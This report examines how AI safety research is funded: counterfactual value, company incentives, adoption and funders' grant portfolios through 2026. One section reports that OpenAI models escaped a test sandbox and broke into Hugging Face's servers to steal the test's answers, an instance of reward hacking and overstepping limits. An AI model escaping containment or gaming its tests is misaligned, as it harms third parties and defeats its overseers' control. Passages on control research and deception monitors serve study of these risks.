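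Delaney and colleagues also predicted some growth in control research, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if its goals are bad. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post asked why they had not listed control as neglected, since companies had published nothing on it and seemed to have little incentive to start. Delaney and colleagues reasoned that control did not conflict with companies' interests, so companies would probably adopt it if outsiders showed that it was promising. Anthropic has since published methods for testing control measures, so this prediction looks right. Paper counts alone would have given the wrong answer, because companies had published nothing on either control or multi-agent safety.

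The evidence suggests that company incentives can change within a year or two when products or models change. Agents became products, and audits of misbehaviour became a routine part of releasing a model. A problem can therefore move from the long-horizon category to the product-aligned one in less time than a typical research programme takes. But companies have shown much less interest in research that is far from any product, which gives some support to critics of adoption metrics.

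Companies' incentives to do safety research can also weaken. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful. Those commitments differ from research topics, but companies' reasons for both include reputation and the prospect of regulation.

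This means that any estimate a funder makes of what companies will do anyway soon goes out of date. Suppose that in 2024 a grantmaker put the chance that a company would do a particular model-organism project anyway at 10 per cent. The grantmaker would then credit the grant with 90 per cent of the project's expected value. If the true chance was 70 per cent, the grant added only a third as much as the grantmaker thought.

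### Present-day harms that companies rarely study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found a large exception to the idea that companies study whatever matters to today's products and leave the future to others. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

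Companies increasingly concentrated their safety research on alignment and testing, and most of this work dealt with models before release. Universities had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words about risks in actual use, such as medical and financial settings, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and factual errors. Only 4 per cent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with any of these. None of the papers dealt with addiction to chatbots or forming relationships with them, although lawsuits had already accused the chatbot service Character.AI of encouraging self-harm among teenagers.

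Companies have commercial reasons to avoid researching some of these subjects, even though the harm is immediate. They hold the records of how people use their products, but a paper showing that a chatbot is addictive could be evidence against its maker in court. Fixing the problem might also mean that people use the product less.

However, the share for universities was only 6 per cent, so commercial incentives cannot explain all of the neglect. Universities may avoid the same subjects because they lack the data. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from universities, and 9 on medical uses, compared with 53. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, companies published 24 and universities 28. Relative to their total output, companies published on accuracy at about twice the universities' rate, and on misinformation at about a third of it. One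 would expect this pattern if companies study a present-day harm mainly when solving it improves the product.

The keyword search misses any paper that describes a harm in other words, and the collection excludes system cards, where companies report some of their tests for persuasion. Strauss and colleagues also took some of their company data from the 2024 count, so the two studies are not fully independent. But the topic comparison applies the same search terms to companies and universities, so missed keywords would have to affect companies much more than universities to produce the gap on misinformation.

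The researchers blame both commercial motives and concern about existential risk. They think that concern led companies to treat the model itself as the source of danger and to prioritize speculative future threats over harms that people already suffer. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that companies ignore long-term problems. Both complaints can be partly right, because alignment research can begin with fears about future systems and continue because it improves current ones, as RLHF did. The neglected work then includes both theory that no product needs yet and studies of harm that might embarrass the company selling the product.

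### Safety's share of company publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates the share of research devoted to safety at three companies. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and fallen clearly at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

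The fall at Anthropic may come from a gap in the data. A commenter pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on the separate *Alignment Science Blog*, which Finke had not included. That blog lists 11 entries for 2024 and 37 for 2025, a large number compared with the 86 Anthropic posts in Finke's whole 2021–2025 sample. Some of those entries also appear on the main site, so not all of them are missing from the sample. Still, if Anthropic was putting more of its safety work on the separate blog each year, the main site would show a decline even if the research had not changed. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

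The comparison between companies also has problems. Google DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its papers. A blog post on a company's front page and a paper in an index represent very different amounts of work, but they count equally. Finke acknowledged this and described the result as an accurate measurement with a dubious connection to what he wanted to know.

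The largest problem is that companies publish selectively, which better data collection would not solve. Another commenter noted that they rarely share research that makes their leading models more capable, while many still publish commercially useful safety work. Safety's share of publications would then be higher than its share of research. Some safety work also stays private, especially on robustness, because a paper that explains a defence can help attackers get around it. The error therefore varies by type of research, and nobody outside the companies knows how large it is.

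Finke recommended the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index as a much better measure. Axios reported that Anthropic came first in the July 2026 edition with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The index assesses how seriously companies take safety overall, and it gives a funder little help in predicting which research topics companies will not pursue. A funder would learn more about that by asking a company's researchers what unpublished work they are doing, although they may not be free to answer.

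## Does adopted work need outside money?

A funder usually cannot see a company's unpublished plans, but it can see what the company adopts. Some critics treat quick adoption as a warning that the company might soon have built the method itself, because a company that adopts an outside method within weeks evidently wanted something like it and had staff who knew how to use it. If they are right, quick adoption is a reason to lower the estimate of what the grant added, even when the method works well.

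Adoption is weaker evidence that a company would have funded the work itself when several companies want the same thing. Suppose a testing tool costs $3 million to build and is worth $1 million to each of five AI companies. No company would build it alone, though they might agree to share the cost. If a philanthropist pays for the tool and gives it away, all five will use it, and the grant deserves full credit. Quick adoption shows that a method is worth more to a company than it costs to adopt, which may be a small fraction of what it cost to invent.

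### What companies would pay for anyway

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a September 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns the suspicion into an economic model. AI companies gain from safety work because it improves their brand and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation. They therefore keep spending on it until another dollar spent on safety earns only as much as another dollar spent on making their models more capable. If a company has a commercial reason to do some piece of safety work, it will do that work anyway, so a funder who pays outsiders to do it changes roughly nothing.

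Suppose a company would spend $20 million on monitoring its models, and a charity pays for $2 million worth of the software the company would otherwise have paid for. The company can now spend $18 million to reach the level of monitoring it wanted, and it will probably spend the other $2 million on capabilities. If the software is public, every company that uses it makes a similar saving. The post's author considers this harm minor, because companies' safety budgets are small.

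The result depends on outside work replacing company work, but some outside work makes company work more productive. If the charity had paid for a method that let each monitoring engineer catch twice as many problems, the company might have hired more engineers, because each would have been worth more to it. Delaney and colleagues expected something like this for control research, which they thought companies would take up once outsiders had shown its promise.

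The author grants that people who care about catastrophic risk may do a job better than whoever the company would otherwise have hired. Without them, a company might improve its safety scores by hiding problems instead of fixing them, producing models that only appear safe. The author also doubts that funders have lost much so far by ignoring this equilibrium, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work that bears on existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). The author dates the change to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

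OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken out of their isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI then tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow research, and deactivated an unreleased prototype that had taken part. This fits the claim that the incident raised what companies will spend on safety, although it is one company's response to its own failure.

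### When preventing failures weakens the response

The post also describes an equilibrium of risk awareness, which it compares to a thermostat. Visible failures worry companies, governments and the public, which leads to more safety work and regulation. These prevent further failures, so people worry less and safety effort falls. Effort settles at whatever level seems adequate given the failures people see, which may be far too low if, for example, models are hiding their intentions. A grant that prevents visible failures removes part of the reason for anyone else to act, so outside money might add little in the long run even if it paid for work that no company would have done.

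A small model shows how strong this effect has to be. Let c be the number of visible failures that would occur with no safety effort, and suppose each unit of total effort E prevents one of them. Companies and governments supply k units of effort for each failure they see, and donors supply x units. Then E = x + k(c − E), which gives

E = (x + kc)/(1 + k).

Each unit of effort from donors raises total effort by 1/(1 + k). With c = 10 and k = 4, total effort without donors is 8, and two failures occur. If donors add 2 units, total effort rises only to 8.4, because companies and governments cut their own effort from 8 to 6.4. The author's view that such grants may be "mostly useless" holds only if k is large. If k is 1, each unit from donors still raises total effort by half a unit.

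Governments responded to the Hugging Face breach, but slowly. DW reported that two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act within days. In September two others proposed standards for securing AI agents, and Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) described Washington as slow to act. By 4 December, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress had three serious proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The White House had also given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. This is some evidence that visible failures prompt government action, but it doesn't show how much weaker the action would have been if someone had prevented the breach.

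Warnings can also come without a failure. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the breach alone might not lead to regulation, but that it followed other alarms. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which worried policymakers because it could find weaknesses in most digital infrastructure. Even the breach happened during an OpenAI test meant to measure dangerous abilities. Research that measures and publishes such abilities can therefore raise awareness, which makes it an exception to the argument. The post's author partly agrees, but worries that tests may also catch problems before they grow into larger warnings.

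The author's advice on AI control is harder to accept. The author would like companies to leave control measures off while AI systems are too weak to take over the world, so that failures stay visible, and to turn the measures on once systems could otherwise take over. But the author doesn't know when systems will reach that point and thinks it could be soon. A company that waited too long might be unable to correct the mistake, and while the measures were off, other people would suffer failures that the measures could have prevented.

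The author recommends funding policy advocacy and research on how to verify treaties instead of near-term safety work. Companies may respond to advocacy too, by lobbying more. The author replies that the extra lobbying would cost companies money and might not cancel the whole effect. A funder of safety research can give much the same answer, since companies may not cut their own safety spending by the full amount of a grant.

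### Legible and illegible problems

Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that adoption can do harm. If company leaders will not release a system until they have solved the problems they recognise, solving one of those problems lets them release it sooner. That leaves researchers less time for illegible problems, which leaders don't recognise and so won't delay a release to solve. Dai's examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) include the danger that advanced AI systems will coordinate so well that power and resources become concentrated, and the possibility that AI systems need to be competent at philosophy before people can rely on them for safety research.

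Suppose a company needs three years to build a powerful system and five years to solve its legible problems, and researchers need eight years to solve an illegible one. If the company's leaders wait for solutions to the legible problems, they will release the system in year five, three years before the illegible problem is solved. A grant that speeds up the legible work by a year widens that gap to four years. If the leaders won't wait, they will release the system in year three with or without the grant, and the grant cuts the time that people live with known faults from two years to one. Whether the grant does good or harm depends on whether unsolved legible problems delay releases.

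Several people who commented on Dai's post doubted that safety problems hold up releases. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to make leaders deploy a system despite clear evidence of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophic problems. Dai replied that the argument still works for whichever problems would hold up a release. Dai's examples for most companies were a model that expresses a desire to cause human extinction and a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. This version is more plausible but covers fewer grants, and a funder has to know what would stop a particular company to apply it. OpenAI's decision to slow its research after the breach suggests that a sufficiently obvious problem can cause some delay.

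Dai's argument also conflicts with the claim that adopted work adds nothing, because the harm occurs only if outside work speeds something up. If a company would have solved a problem just as soon without a donor's money, that money cannot have brought the release forward. A critic can argue that a particular grant was wasted or that it was dangerous, but evidence for either claim weakens the other.

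One commenter distrusted any argument that good work is bad because other people will respond to it badly, and suggested that fixing the response might be better. Dai answered that the case against capabilities research has the same form, since a more capable model also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Another commenter worried that the legible problems might mostly be the important ones, in which case Dai's advice would send scarce researchers into fruitless speculation. Neither objection refutes Dai, but both make the argument depend on judgments about particular problems.

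Some practical researchers may already be following a version of Dai's advice. A commenter recalled a 2023 talk in which Buck Shlegeris imagined a company about to build a transformative AI system and asked what research done today could improve its safety plan. The commenter interpreted this as a search for problems that companies overlook now but will recognise by the time they need a solution. On that reading, the two camps disagree mainly about which problems companies will recognise without help. Dai doubts they will recognise the philosophical ones. The practical researchers expect failures in increasingly capable models to make most problems obvious, and want to have methods ready by then.

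The Hugging Face breach is an example of what they expect. OpenAI at first treated it mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. One case doesn't show that philosophical problems will become obvious in the same way, because they may never cause an incident traceable to them.

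Research chosen by Shlegeris's method is hard to judge by adoption. Companies might ignore it for years and then adopt it quickly once they recognised the problem. An early count would make it look useless, and a later one might make it look like something the companies would have built anyway.

Dai also concludes that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and that researchers should consider moving on once a problem becomes legible. Another commenter replied that if problems become legible gradually, working on a partly legible one is probably a good way to make it more legible.

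### RLHF as a test case

Almost everyone now agrees that companies adopted RLHF, but people still disagree about what the early work on it added. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that choice in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought training on human ratings was the simplest plausible way to align a model. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, partly because people would find it hard to judge the consequences of a model's actions. He was more interested in methods that address this problem, such as debate between AI systems. But those methods also learn from expensive human judgments, and most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought such training was impractical.

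Christiano argued that researchers had to solve the basic problem first. Few people would work on the failures of RLHF before anyone had built it, and building it would show which of the predicted failures were real. It would also teach safety researchers how to turn a theory into a working system. In Dai's terms, work on a legible problem can be a prerequisite for work on an illegible one. Dai accepts that this is possible but asks whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

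Christiano also denied that RLHF had greatly sped up the arrival of dangerous AI. He wrote that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that it was increasingly certain that someone else would have developed RLHF. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

A commenter found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT. According to the commenter, RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and its effect was comparable to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The commenter attributed most of that effect to RLHF. They also pointed out that Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF training, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

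Christiano replied that a free and convenient chat product impressed people because they had not noticed how good language models had become, and that they would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, not realising how broadly the commenter defined investment in AI. The commenter put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept a rise of 2 to 5 per cent. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected the extra money to go more directly into building general AI. Both estimates are for the whole product, so the effect of RLHF alone would be smaller.

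Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, seemed to offer a natural experiment. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it on example conversations without RLHF. It behaved so badly that the commenter called it economically unviable and took this as evidence that RLHF had made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney poorly, because it repeated itself, which earlier models trained without RLHF had not done. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users another way to manipulate it. The comparison gives the critic some support, but the participants did not know how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

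The wide adoption of RLHF does little to settle this dispute, because it was almost certain to happen either way. If many companies were about to invent RLHF, they would all be using it by now. If OpenAI's researchers had found something that nobody else would have found for years, the other companies would have copied it.

To answer this usefully, we would need to estimate how long other companies would have taken to build RLHF and what they would have used instead. No unconnected company had built it by the time ChatGPT appeared, which slightly favours the critic. Christiano attributed this to his team having started before RLHF mattered commercially, and said others would have built it once it did.

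That explanation reduces the credit Christiano can claim as well as the blame. If others would soon have developed RLHF, his team's main contribution was to let researchers start on the harder methods sooner. He conceded that this had worked less well than he hoped, because he had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on fairly small language models and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work seemed to succeed only on models more advanced than GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime.

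### How outside work can still matter

Christiano also argued that early work pushed companies toward a cleaner, more flexible method. Without it, they might have used a collection of hacks with no easy way to change what the model was rewarded for. If he was right, the early work had value even though companies would have adopted something anyway.

Suppose a company would take 12 months to build its own monitoring method, which would then prevent one unit of harm a month until the end of year five, or 48 units in total. If donors pay for an equally good method that is ready now, the total is 60, so the grant adds 12. If the outside method prevents a quarter more harm each month and the company keeps it, the total is 75 and the grant adds 27, of which 15 come from the method's higher quality. But if the outside method prevents a quarter less and the company keeps it because switching is inconvenient,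 the total is 45. The grant then does harm, because the company prevents 3 fewer units than it would have with its own method, despite starting a year earlier. These figures assume that the company never improves its method, so they probably exaggerate the effect of quality in both directions.

Outsiders can also offer independence, which a company cannot provide for itself. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to assess how its models had behaved. The two groups were to publish their findings, and OpenAI planned to use them in its own technical report. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a credible assessment, but it could turn to these groups only because they already existed. Donors such as Coefficient Giving had helped fund Redwood before OpenAI needed it.

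The White House deadline for hiring outside auditors could weaken the case for donor funding. Once companies have to pay for outside assessments, donors who keep funding the same work may be covering costs the companies would otherwise pay. Donors might still have a reason to fund it, because an auditor who depends on a company for income has an incentive to please it.

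## What do grant portfolios show?

If adoption metrics have pulled donors' money toward products, the shift should appear in their grants. The evidence is patchy because funders publish their grants late and incompletely, and the field has grown so fast that a count from 2024 describes a much smaller field than today's.

### The funders in 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) tracks thirteen funders. Manifund is itself a small funder and runs a website where donors can support publicly posted projects. The table gives the bulletin's November 2026 figures for eight of the thirteen.

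| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Its own projection |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring material that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | Its stated maximum, which includes work outside AI safety |
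| Astralis Foundation | unknown | $100M | Its own goal, from a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | Recommendations from its main round, which may still change |
| Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
| Transformative AI Fund (the Long-Term Future Fund until August 2026) | $1.2M | $4M | Roughly what the old fund had left when it closed |

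Most of the 2026 figures are forecasts, and some are unreliable. A summer estimate of $350 million for Longview's total came from doubling its apparent giving in the first half of the year. Even the 2025 figure for Coefficient depends on what is counted. Manifund added up the public grants of two Coefficient funds, while Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

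By Manifund's figures, Coefficient provided about 72 per cent of the thirteen funders' money in 2025 and will provide about 54 per cent in 2026. These shares are rough because Manifund's table counts some money twice. They also understate the reach of Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz personally supplied $29 million of the SFF's $63 million main round and is helping to pay for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give about $45 million in its first round.

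The Long-Term Future Fund, the smallest in the table, used to be an important source of money for independent researchers, especially those with unusual ideas. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, in 100 to 200 grants, but made only 20 grants in 2025. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. Lightcone Commons may take over some of this role, and its evaluators include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent sceptics of current safety methods. Lightcone Commons had not published its first grants by November.

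Donors' ties to AI companies could also affect which research gets funded. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. In an online discussion of those pledges, one commenter predicted that donors who made their fortunes at Anthropic would share its assumptions, for example that alignment is solvable and that building more capable models helps to solve it. The commenter expected these donors to fund technical researchers working in or alongside AI companies rather than people campaigning against the companies. The original post's author broadly agreed that most of the money would go to technical work, and urged individual donors to fund political advocacy instead.

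This worry overlaps only partly with the criticism of adoption metrics. For example, a theory of how to align superintelligence isn't product-aligned, but a donor with company ties could fund a great deal of work on it because it threatens no current business. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published the list, so nobody can yet check how it will choose.

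Other funders have tried to keep their distance from AI companies. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies, but by default gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to avoid a financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. The SFF's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants to fund efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits and off-switches, which few AI companies would welcome.

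### The 2024 count

In October 2024, an outside analyst spent a few hours sorting the grants in the public database of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient. The database listed $28 million for technical AI safety so far that year. The analyst classed 68 per cent of it as evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do or how they behave. Excluding those grants, technical funding had fallen about 80 per cent from its 2022 peak. The analyst concluded that very little money went directly to making AI systems safe, and the cynical version of the worry was that people would learn exactly when dangerous systems had arrived and then do nothing about it.

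The analyst classified most grants by title alone and warned that there would be errors. An Open Philanthropy staff member agreed with most of the analysis and explained that many of the grants came from a single call for benchmarks. But the $28 million was not comparable with the totals for 2022 and 2023, because two months of the year remained and some approved grants were not yet on the website. The staff member also disputed that evaluations do nothing for safety, arguing that people may put more effort into safeguards, especially costly ones, if they can see what a model can do and how quickly models are improving.

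Hazell, who works at Coefficient, later put the technical team's grants for all of 2024 at $40 million, about $12 million more than the analyst could have seen. Depending on how much of that $12 million went to evaluations, their share for the year was between about 48 and 78 per cent. Evaluations took a large part of the money either way, but the analyst's figure was less precise than it looked.

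The 80 per cent fall also depends on the choice of starting year. If evaluations were 68 per cent of $28 million, other technical work received about $9 million, which implies about $45 million in 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists one award of $16.6 million for a group of alignment projects, including interpretability, that Open Philanthropy had chosen through an earlier call. If the 2022 total included that award, the award made up more than a third of it, and without it the fall would be about two thirds. One large call therefore raised the 2022 peak and another shaped the 2024 mix, so the fall reflects what Open Philanthropy requested in its calls as much as any steady trend.

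### Are benchmark grants product-aligned?

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a separate complaint about two of the benchmark grants, worrying that safety money would help make agents more capable. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.05 million to a Princeton professor for a benchmark of how well AI agents do software engineering, and about $550,000 to a Carnegie Mellon professor for one on the web-based work of software engineers, managers and accountants. The critic pointed out that both professors were developing agents themselves. The Carnegie Mellon professor had co-founded a company whose main project was an open-source agent for writing software.

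Open Philanthropy had anticipated this. When the call launched, one of its staff said that people who build a benchmark have to put some effort into a capable agent, because a weak one would understate what existing models can do. The staff member added that Open Philanthropy expected most of the effort to go into measurement. Others defended the grants as a way to bring respected academics into safety research. One commenter thought the money would probably be wasted if it led to only one extra safety researcher after a year, but almost certainly well spent if it led to ten.

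These two grants look product-aligned. A good test of office work gives a company something to train toward, and a high score helps it sell the product. Governments can also use the same test as a warning that agents are about to do many people's jobs or run large projects unsupervised, which is the use Open Philanthropy's staff had in mind. Product-aligned work can still be worth funding if companies would not have published such a test themselves, or would have made it easier to pass.

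Other evaluations have no such appeal. If researchers test whether a model can hide a dangerous ability, a high score may force the company to delay a release. The analyst's category included both kinds of test, so the 68 per cent is not an estimate of how much money went to product-aligned research. Grant titles often don't contain enough information to tell the two kinds apart.

### Where the money has gone since

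Coefficient has since expanded its funding, committing $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. According to NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures $160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research*, Resolution argues that current AI models can contribute meaningfully to theoretical work on alignment. It will also pass some of the money on to outside researchers.

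Coefficient Giving describes three other large commitments. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, will receive $68 million over three. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety. Together with the Resolution grant, these commitments total about $308 million. The grants to Resolution and Tsimerman, which fund work far from any current product, make up about 55 per cent of that.

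These examples may not represent the whole portfolio, because Coefficient chose them for a post that also invited people to found ambitious new organisations and so had reason to pick bold ones. But a funder that judged research mainly by whether companies use it now would be unlikely to make a theoretical project its largest safety grant.

A repeat of the 2024 count would miss most of this because, as Manifund noticed, Coefficient's public database does not include the Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman grants. Those grants are together worth more than $240 million, about as much as all 75 grants that the database lists for Coefficient's main AI fund in 2026. The database therefore omits roughly half the money and almost all of the largest investment in theory.

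### What recent calls ask for

Funders say what they want when they invite proposals, so their calls for proposals are better evidence of their reasons than lists of grants. Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million over five months for 21 research areas in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It marked eight as favourites and said it would set a high bar for three. Most of the favourites involve experiments on existing language models, such as searching for inputs that make a model pursue forbidden goals or testing whether a model only pretends to accept its training.

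The detailed criteria in Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) mostly required evidence from real models rather than adoption. Researchers who used a model's internal workings to steer or monitor it had to compare their method with the strongest alternatives, including prompting the model. Theorists had to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and check that real neural networks didn't commonly violate their claims. For research on inputs that cause misbehaviour, Open Philanthropy excluded ordinary mistakes and hallucinations because it expected companies to reduce these as they made models more capable. This argument about counterfactual value works against product-aligned proposals.

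Open Philanthropy set a high bar for three areas: new model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It advised applicants who had a choice to pick something else. It wrote that research on new designs and on the nature of agency had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and admitted that it might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals in all three areas. For superintelligence, it offered planning grants of three or six months to help people develop an idea, and asked for some opportunity to get real-world feedback.

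The call gave theorists a reason to switch to experiments on current models, much as adoption metrics would. But Open Philanthropy's stated objection was that such theory had made little progress, and a funder with no interest in products could hold the same view. Open Philanthropy also accepted that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques, and thought the work might still prove useful if AI progress slowed or AI assistants could speed up the research. One of its eight favourites, estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by testing, was meant for people with strong theoretical backgrounds.

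The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came closer to asking for adoption when it launched the Alignment Project, a fund backed by governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability to deliver, and whether the research is "actionable". For the last criterion, applicants had to explain how others would use their findings, and reviewers would consider how the work fitted "industry or regulatory needs". The government also made a commercial case for the project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports its claim that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to wider use of AI.

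UK AISI's alignment grants don't look like they were chosen for how likely companies are to adopt the results. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that reviewers shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications and funded 60, with £27 million available in total. The projects range over mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. One group of economists will apply the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Two Stanford researchers will test a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes another project, in which Benjamin Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically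 misaligned system. That project would be hard to justify by what companies need this year.

UK AISI had sought such proposals. *Our priority research areas* lists its research areas roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains that UK AISI staff deliberately chose areas they thought the safety community underrated. Those choices probably influenced the awards more than one line about industry needs did.

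OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to these grants, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection. However, the guidance allowed each funder to score full applications by its own criteria, so companies could have had some say. The awards don't suggest that they used any influence to favour their products.

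When AI companies gave money through their own fund, it went to more immediate subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The grants followed calls for proposals on biological threats, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. One pays Apollo Research to build monitors for agents that secretly pursue their own goals. This comparison is small, but it suggests that who chooses the projects matters at least as much as who pays for them.

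The Alignment Project may also have been a one-off. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). UK AISI now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

Schmidt Sciences mainly asks for research that improves understanding of AI. Its *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares the development of leading models to alchemy and says that science cannot yet explain what makes an AI system trustworthy. The first aim of its 2026 call, set out in *Schmidt Sciences’ request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI*, is to explain why models still learn goals that fail in new conditions despite their developers' safety measures. Schmidt also wants the research to enable trustworthy deployment, so it has present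 uses in mind too. For a separate call on interpretability, Ohio State's *Event Recap* (2026) lists grants of $300,000 to $1 million for methods that detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. These methods would be useful in products now and might help with later systems. Schmidt had announced no awards from either call by November, so its requests cannot be compared with the projects it chose.

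### Why the mix is hard to interpret

These portfolios don't show why funders rejected proposals. A shortage of grantmakers could produce the same mix as a preference for adoption. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote before the 2025 call that a lack of staff had held back its grantmaking for a year or two. The shortage remained two years later, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which was written to recruit staff for Coefficient's AI teams. It estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that most of this money would otherwise go unspent.

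Suppose a grantmaker has 400 hours and plenty of money, and every proposal costs $1 million. Checking a benchmark proposal takes 10 hours because its aims and methods are familiar. Checking a theoretical one takes 40 because the grantmaker has to learn the theory first. The grantmaker therefore has time to approve 40 benchmark projects or 10 theoretical ones. Even if each theoretical project is worth three times as much as a benchmark, funding only benchmarks gives a total value of 40, against 30 for funding only theory. The portfolio would then contain only benchmarks, although the grantmaker doesn't care about adoption and thinks theory is more valuable per dollar. If the funder had only $10 million, it could fund just 10 projects of either kind, and theory would give a total value of 30, against 10 for benchmarks.

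The difference in checking time could be larger or smaller, but Open Philanthropy's doubts about its own expertise suggest that theory was harder for its staff to assess. It also described its 21 areas as biased toward subjects its evaluators knew. Hiring a few grantmakers who understand theory might therefore alter the mix of grants more than any change in the funder's views about adoption.

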